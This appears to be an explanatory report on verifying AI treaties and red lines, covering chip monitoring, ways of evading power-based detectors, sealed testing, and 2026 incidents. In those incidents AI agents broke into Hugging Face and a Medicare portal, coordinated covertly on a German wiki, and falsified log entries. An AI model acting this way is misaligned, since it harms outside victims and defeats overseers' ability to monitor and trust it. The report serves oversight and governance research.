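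Other researchers use the way a chip's power use varies over time rather than its total. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation and weight updates, which produces a regular pattern in the current. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two earlier trials from the same year that used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp's software identified training from a chip's current with 97 per cent accuracy, even in families of models it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari's software reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip, using statistics from the chips. Both did much worse against some disguises that the software had not encountered, with detection as low as 48 per cent in one study and 43 per cent in the other. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98 per cent by adding a test for each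 weight update.

In Kimpson's own trial, published on 24 November 2026, he taught software to recognise declared work and flag everything else, rather than to recognise training. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and collected 23.4 hours of readings while the chip idled, ran a model or trained one. The software learned only from the idle and running periods. It then flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training inside ordinary use, the software caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

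These are excellent results for a single chip with a very small model (168 million weights). At the same false-alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson did not test larger groups of chips, but a verifier could plausibly ignore alarms unless many chips trigger them together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. He also did not test disguises that adapt to the detector, which a determined state would use.

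Kimpson found that an owner can hide some training from the verifier's alarm by training a model while the verifier is recording declared work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 stretches of training to 340 of declared work completely hid one type of disguised training. Ordinary training still set off the alarm, so a simple test of the equipment would not have exposed the fault. Leaving legitimate work out of the recording is easier to notice, because the alarm then sounds almost constantly. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording in person, spread it over several days, and test the alarm with work that closely resembles what an owner might hide.

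An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI calculations also set it off, so an inspector would have to ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

A meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, finds in simulated meter readings that software can detect training hidden in declared use. However, the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can suppress the regular pattern in power use that reveals training.

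### Traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, so a verifier could tap the connections. A tap between individual chips would handle around a terabyte a second and a tap between servers around a tenth of that, so either would have to save random samples rather than all the traffic. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers much easier to build, because a tap between chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Neither kind is useful if the traffic is encrypted and the verifier doesn't have the key. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the samples that a cluster ran only the program its owner declared.

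*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes moving the tap to the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A tap there does not interfere with the chips, and the two sides do not have to agree on a processor that both trust. It produces evidence that a verifier can later compare with re-run work, but it does not by itself stop covert work inside the building.

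Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips could make some forbidden training impractical. Suppose two groups train a model with 100 billion weights and exchange an update of two bytes per weight after every step. Each exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 200 seconds over a connection of one gigabyte per second. In a run of a million steps, the exchanges alone would take more than six years. The same connection would hardly slow down answers to customers, which need only a few bytes per fragment of text.

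Training methods that communicate less weaken this limit a lot. If the groups exchanged updates once every 100 steps, the wait would fall to 23 days, although the model might learn less efficiently. The limit also doesn't stop a single group large enough to break the rule alone. And the verifier needs assurance that nobody rewires the site after the inspection, a problem Shavit set aside.

Classifying workloads, as the power trials do, would be enough to check a simple rule such as "these chips may run models but not train them". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* applies this method to the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which allows monitored chips to run existing models. Classification cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, because a verifier needs the contents of the run to do that.

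### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware-enabled mechanisms come closest to showing what a declared chip ran. The simplest version builds on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can then record which program, weights and data the chip used and sign the record with a secret key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a stronger version that would place a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure.

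In the design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, the guarantee processor monitors every instruction and all data that enter or leave the AI chip. It can count operations across a whole training run without counting any twice, and a treaty could require it to stop the chip at an agreed limit. A single enclosed processor is easier to protect than a whole AI chip, but if an attacker defeats the enclosure, the entire check fails. The paper proposes using chips' existing counters for domestic rules on cooperative companies and keeping the enclosed processors for checks between states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both retrofitting existing chips and designing new ones.

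Security is the main obstacle. Baker and colleagues point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module from Intel, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Chip makers compete on speed, and security features can slow a chip down. The company that designed the chip, or the government behind it, may also have built in a secret way around the check. Baker and colleagues suggest dismantling a random sample of chips layer by layer under a microscope to compare them with the published design, but this is slow and destroys the chips.

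### Cameras, inspectors and shutdown

Cameras and visits are much less ambitious, and states already know how to use them. The IAEA leaves tamper-evident cameras in nuclear plants, and data centres usually have security cameras anyway. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear sites. The host would probably insist on escorting them everywhere.

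The other methods depend on these checks to confirm that nobody has disconnected a sensor, bypassed a tap or swapped a chip, though the checks don't show what a chip is calculating. Resident inspectors could carry them out at unpredictable times and supervise the kind of recordings Kimpson's method needs.

Shutdown is easier to verify than any particular use, because the verifier only has to establish that the chips are doing nothing. The verifier can cut and seal the power supply, install a camera and read the meter. Since the owner can start the chips again, the verifier must keep watching throughout the shutdown. The model weights also remain on storage devices, and someone could copy them to another site.

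In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building an off-switch into future chips, with thousands of independent security blocks spread across each chip to make the switch much harder for an attacker to disable. A government might still refuse to buy chips that a rival could turn off during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would reduce that danger but could also delay the response to a real violation.

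### Testing a secret model in sealed hardware

Most of these methods eventually require someone to examine weights or training data that the owner wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have checked and disconnected from the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of its training record, and later loads the record itself into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the hashes match, re-runs the selected parts and reports whether they passed.

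Confidential computing aims to give similar protection on ordinary commercial hardware. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia has extended confidential computing from single processors to groups of AI chips and the connections between them, which is essential for testing large models.

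*Attestable Audits* (2025) shows how a verifier could use such hardware to test a model for a dangerous capability:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on a test program and inspect its code.
2. The sealed hardware loads the program and issues an attestation, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends its weights in encrypted form, and the verifier sends its questions in the same way.
4. The program runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed certificate that contains the hashes of the weights and the test.
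5. When the developer puts the model into service, the hardware issues a similar certificate with each answer. If the hash of the weights matches the one from the test, the customer is using the model that the verifier tested.

The developer does not see the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them. The verifier learns almost nothing about the weights, because a pass or fail result reveals at most one bit, while a model with 100 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits.

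Companies already sell parts of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft runs a language-model service inside sealed hardware and publishes which models and software versions it has approved. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

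The method has the same security problems as the hardware it runs on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have moved towards designs that run fast but give up resistance to physical attack. This is a serious weakness when the inspected state owns the building, though it is acceptable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to secure its buildings. An international test should therefore take place at a site that both sides guard.

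A sealed test is also a poor way to bring out a model's best performance. A program that both sides approved in advance would not have found the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Human testers could adapt, but only if they see intermediate results, which may reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest physically isolating the testers while they work, or using AI agents whose memory the operators can erase afterwards. The agents would need to be very good at eliciting other models' abilities, and the developer would have to trust them not to leak anything.

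*Attestable Audits* also tests a compressed copy of the model, because its sealed hardware can handle only smaller models, and treats the result as valid for the full model. This is risky when checking a ban on a capability, since the compressed copy may be less capable than the original.

A matching hash also doesn't establish what a model can do. The same weights can do more with better tools or without safety filters, and a small amount of extra training changes the hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a partial solution that certifies the base model together with any added weights and standing instructions, but no certificate shows that the developer isn't running another model elsewhere.

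### Six layers and the Oxford design

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. To do so, a layer must establish that the declared work is what the owner claims, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared chips.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main drawback |
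|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs from the chips | Hard to secure, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, with re-running on trusted chips | Imprecise, with several methods unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
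| Interviews | Staff who reveal one by accident | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

A violator will target whichever of the four claims is hardest to check. A layer that catches 95 per cent of false records but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres offers about 30 per cent protection against a careful state. Using several layers helps because a state that tampers with chips or sensors needs engineers, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Such teams could shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

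*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, relies more on equipment. One scheme it proposes mainly uses simple, single-purpose verification devices inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run checks on secret material. This resembles Baker and colleagues' sensors, taps and trusted clusters, but the Oxford team makes harsher assumptions. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The Oxford team assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly, so its scheme has to cover small data centres too.

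According to the Oxford report, rules on computations in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think programmes for whistleblowers and interviews could start with little preparation, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. On either view, an agreement signed next year would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and inspections, with verification equipment added later.

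Some narrower checks could come sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods that could be ready within about a year to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The United States could demand such checks as a condition of sale, but not for chips that a rival makes for itself.

Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with secure chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing today's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $600 billion, although newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. External devices should cost far less, but a precise check might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

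Research budgets have been tiny by comparison, and they suggest that the five years of serious effort had hardly begun by 2025. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for guarantee processors of the type Petrie proposed, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general.

### When a permitted workload produces a prohibited capability

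Suppose all the equipment works, and the verifier confirms that a developer used its chips only to train one model, with $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, under a ceiling of $10^{24}$, and on exactly the data it declared. The developer has complied with the compute limit, but the model might still be able to help someone make a chemical weapon. Inspecting the training data would catch an obvious collection of attack software, but a model can also learn dangerous skills from ordinary programming and science.

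Measurements from outside the chip reveal even less about the result. Kimpson included a training run that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing, and his system flagged it just like a real one. It is more worrying that the chips will show permitted use throughout if an existing model gains a forbidden ability from a better scaffold or more computing time per problem.

Chip monitoring can, however, stop a developer from submitting a harmless model for testing while keeping a more capable one. A genuine training record identifies the actual weights, and sealed hardware lets a verifier test them without taking them away. Interpreting a failure is still as hard for the verifier as for any other tester.

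## Detecting a violation after it has happened

Chip monitoring can show which model a developer trained, but not what the model does when it runs. To check a red line on behaviour, such as a ban on unauthorised access or copying, a verifier looks for traces of a violation. A model that breaks into another organisation's computers usually leaves records on both the developer's machines and the victim's. A monitor may also raise an alarm, the victim may complain, or an employee may report it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during training or testing, and the timing of these incidents shows that such traces can go unnoticed for some time.

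### What has to be in place beforehand

Investigators depend on logs kept at the time of the violation. A useful log records the time of each action, the model version, the task, the account and the system the model reached. Even OpenAI's logs had gaps. When METR investigated the company's worst incident, it received start and end times for each agent's run but had to reconstruct approximate times for individual actions.

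The log may also have to include the model's written reasoning, depending on how the parties word the rule. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that had internet access because of a misconfiguration, although the company had told them they did not. One recognised that its target was real and carried on, while another stopped when it realised this. A ban on unauthorised access covers both. If the parties ban only knowingly breaking in, the rule covers just the model that carried on, and an investigator has to read the reasoning to tell the two apart.

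A log also has to be hard to rewrite. One standard technique gives each entry $e_i$ a hash that depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

If the developer regularly deposits the latest hash with a verifier, the verifier can detect later changes to old entries, because changing an entry changes every hash after it. This doesn't reveal actions that were never logged.

Somebody must also have a duty to report what the logs show, by a deadline and to a named authority. An investigator needs the right to see the records without being invited.

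### Who noticed first in 2026

| Case | Unauthorised activity | Who noticed first | Developer traced it to its models | Affected party heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic, in a later review | 24 July | 27 July |
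| German wiki | About two months, including June | Apparently the wiki's moderators | Unknown | Unknown |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, a separate security alert on 19 July led its staff to files that its agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The match between these two independent sets of records linked the attack to OpenAI's models nine days after it began.

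The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. It then waited another 29 days before emailing the agency, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the message almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

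OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but now thought it better to do so "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and found three breaches of its own within a day. The earliest were about three months old. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. In one incident, a public software registry's automatic defences had removed a malicious package that a model had uploaded, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

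SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outsiders investigated the wiki case. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on a German programming wiki, and its moderators began deleting the pages in June. A group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. They counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company looked at the site.

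The researchers published on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

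Four cases are too few for a reliable average. The table also cannot include violations that nobody has found, so the typical delay may well be longer than in these cases.

### Warnings that came in time

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own finding that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, staff took the compromised server offline and fixed the flaws they had found, but the tests resumed two days later. The managers responsible for incidents had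 not understood what the communication between agents meant.

The company had gathered the evidence but failed at the judgement stage of the verification cycle, so better logs alone would not have fixed the problem.

Serious violations are hard to detect partly because they are rare. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one run in 1,000 would have raised about 141 false alarms alongside those six, and staff who routinely dismiss false alarms may dismiss a real one.

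OpenAI now uses AI monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so a verifier should ask for tests on incidents the monitor's designers have not studied.

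### What METR's investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and answered seven questions that the two sides had agreed in advance. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

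The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also reconstructed the sequence of events and the agents' stated reasons.

The investigators could do this because they had around 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a much broader one. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant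 message-board activity. Any verifier who receives records from the party under investigation should run this kind of check.

Several important matters remained open:

- The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.
- The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.
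- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored them. The team thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much, but could not be sure.

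There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

Critics objected more to the terms of the review. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators had only days to read thousands of pages. The comparison seems unfair as a description of the transcripts, which were nearly complete for the week of the attack, but it fits the review's scope better. The review did not cover a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, or earlier misbehaviour in training.

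David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for its access. METR acknowledges that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

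According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to go further by looking for the particular training that caused the behaviour and judging whether the developer's remedy would work. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower report first.

### Who has to report, and who may speak

Krueger wants dozens of properly independent people to do this work. Somebody has to learn of a possible violation before anyone can send them, and the law still does little to help anyone find out.

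| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | The EU's whistleblower directive, since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Mainly the state's general employment law |

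The EU's reporting duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary code of practice allows two days to report the most serious damage to critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki incident but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. It is also less clear how the Act applies to a research model that its developer never puts on the market, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

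California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like those at Hugging Face and the wiki. That seems right for California, since nobody was hurt and a company could easily argue that the catastrophic threshold was not met. A red line against unauthorised access would need a wider definition, under which the access alone counts as an incident.

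None of these three laws appears to require a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into, though general data-protection rules sometimes do. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they would welcome this. In September, OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents.

Employees can fill some of the gaps because they may know about a violation that outsiders can't see. If each person who knows has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 people will, but only a 23 per cent chance with five people. In practice their choices are not independent, because one dismissal can deter all of them from reporting.

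Legal protection is meant to make each of them more likely to report. California's new law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It would probably not have protected the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters, because they went to a news agency and because the wiki incident was far from catastrophic. The European directive covers more kinds of worker and, in some circumstances, protects them if they go public, but it is uncertain how much it helps an engineer in San Francisco.

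Treaty proposals would add the interviews that Baker and colleagues describe, so inspectors would not have to wait for someone to volunteer. A treaty could also require developers to notify the victim's government directly and each government to staff a point of contact at all hours. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September might provide such a contact for those two countries. With one in place, OpenAI would not have had to email a public inbox, but the 29-day delay before it sent the email would have remained.

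### Violations without a victim, and records without a neutral keeper

Every method so far works best when somebody outside the company suffers a loss. Someone who gets a model's help making a chemical weapon will not complain about it. A model that copies itself to another machine inside its developer's data centre may harm nobody at the time. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no logs of what it does. For these violations, a verifier depends on monitors and staff, or on police work after a weapon appears.

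Even when there is a victim, the suspected developer usually holds most of the evidence. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 AI chips and spending more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations. No current outside body could repeat that search, so a verifier would have to check a sample or test OpenAI's search method on planted examples. It could also collect victims' logs and compare them with the developer's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with their records on 20 July.

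Some harm is also done before any investigation can start. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents began by running code on one machine and gained administrative control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A response within an hour could have prevented much of that, but one after nine days could only limit what followed. If a model or a thief copies weights to a machine outside the developer's control, even a response within an hour may be too late.

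### Would the risk of exposure deter developers?

Supporters of after-the-fact detection reply that it does not have to be quick or certain to deter violations. Tax inspectors audit few returns, yet the risk of an audit makes most people who might cheat hesitate. A developer that expects to be found out through logs, victims or employees has a reason to follow the rule.

The reply works best for deliberate violations by a company with a reputation and customers to lose. It works less well for a developer that expects the forbidden model to give it a decisive lead before anyone finds out. Both companies say the 2026 incidents were accidents, which the threat of exposure cannot deter directly, though it can make a company more careful. Anthropic looked for problems only because OpenAI had gone public, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble. OpenAI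 found the Medicare breach through its review after the Hugging Face attack.

Exposure may also deter companies from reporting. If an incident that the developer reports costs it $F_{\text{reported}}$, and a hidden one costs it $F_{\text{hidden}}$ with probability $q$ of discovery, a company that cares only about these costs will report when

$$F_{\text{reported}} < q \times F_{\text{hidden}}.$$

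If outsiders would discover one hidden incident in four, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than four times the loss from reporting it. Kwon's admission about Medicare suggests that the chance of discovering such breaches is much lower than one in four. Regulators would then need very heavy penalties for concealment, very light ones for prompt reports, or better ways for victims to notice breaches.

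## Verification between states

Heavy penalties for concealment need a regulator to impose them, and no regulator can fine the United States or China. If either government suspects the other of crossing a red line, it has to rely on evidence that the other government mostly controls.

Verification between states also requires a verifier both sides will believe. METR's findings about OpenAI may persuade people in Washington, but Beijing has little reason to accept an American group's word about an American company. The US government would be just as reluctant to rely on China's cyberspace regulator. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing also lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks, so American testers have no obvious counterpart. International inspectors would help, but a host government can still refuse individual inspectors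 from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), even though the agency recruits from many countries.

Inspection can also serve as spying. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) lists what a monitor might learn while checking the size of a training run: how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. The access that reassures one side may also reveal the other side's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later war. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building, as they would in a data centre.

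Finally, a missed violation may shift power. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each, but a hidden AI project could matter far more if a lead of several months became permanent. Suppose cheating is worth $G$ to a state if nobody detects it in time, and costs it $P$ if somebody does. With a probability $q$ of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

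$$q > \frac{G}{G+P}.$$

A 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, but the verifier needs 99 per cent if the gain is 99 times the penalty. No method described so far has demonstrated a detection rate that high against a determined state.

### What older treaties can teach

In 1963, negotiators disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. To illustrate the stakes, suppose that seismographs record 50 ambiguous tremors a year (an invented figure) and inspectors choose among them at random.

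| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find one | Chance that 7 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Seven inspections would probably expose a whole programme of tests, but neither number would reliably catch a single explosion. (Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious tremors first.) Negotiators therefore have to decide how large a violation they need to catch before they can work out how many inspections to ask for.

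The top row is the relevant one for AI. A state needs more than one nuclear test to build an arsenal, but a single forbidden training run may produce the finished model. Other countries can also record the seismic waves from an underground test without permission, while a training run sends out no comparable signal.

The IAEA has gone further than the negotiators of 1963 in defining what its inspectors must detect. It sets a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of unused weapons-ready material within about a month, and the loss of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it can be used in a bomb, within about a year.

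A treaty on compute could copy this. If the parties want to detect diverted chips before a secret run reaches $C$ operations, and the inspectors need a time $t$ to notice, the significant quantity of chips is

$$N = \frac{C}{F \times u \times t}.$$

If inspectors take 90 days to detect hidden chips, about 320 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could reach a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in that time. Reaching $10^{25}$ would take about 3,200 chips, and $10^{27}$ about 320,000. Inspectors could use these figures to work out how accurate their chip count has to be.

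The comparison with plutonium fails in two ways. The IAEA has kept the 8-kilogram figure for decades, but a threshold for chips would have to fall as algorithms improve. Stolen plutonium also leaves a shortfall in the owner's accounts, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material, but accurate accounts of that material did not reveal that Iraq was working on a bomb at undeclared sites. The agency later introduced the Additional Protocol, under which countries that accept it provide more information and wider access.

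Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors routinely visit declared plants and stores, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpiles. On paper, the convention also covers undeclared sites, because any member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the visit. To protect its secrets, the host may use "managed access", for example by covering equipment or limiting inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random.

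No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to reveal some of what it knew, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring a few such inspections every year, so that a request would no longer be seen as an accusation.

Timing is a harder problem to fix. Under the convention, inspectors may wait up to 108 hours between arriving in the country and entering the site. Chemicals often leave traces that last longer than that, but an operator can stop a training run and delete the files in minutes. Thousands of chips are much harder to remove, so challenge inspections suit a ban on undeclared chips better than a ban on a particular kind of training.

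The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a large weapons programme for years. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and partly to the technology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets.

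An AI data centre can be seen from outside, like a missile silo, but its equipment can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes, like a fermenter. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, AI is easier to monitor than biology. This is no longer true once someone can adapt an open-weight model on a few machines. A ban on using such a model to help make weapons would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention.

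### MIRI's plan to gather the chips

Scher and colleagues wrote the most complete treaty design. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. They want to postpone such AI until somebody can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Earlier sections covered the draft's compute ceilings, and the rest of it is mostly about who would enforce them and how.

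The United States and China would lead the coalition and begin as the only members of its executive council. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions, but the draft also supports separate checks by each country, so neither would have to trust the conclusions of the other or of an international body.

Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Owners would then have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect small companies as well as large ones. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access, mainly to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. If engineers later built reliable tamper-resistant controls into the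 chips, the coalition could allow more uses with fewer inspections.

Gathering chips in fewer places makes them easier to count and inspect. It also gives a rival a list of the buildings that hold nearly all of a country's AI capacity, which the rival could use to choose targets in a war.

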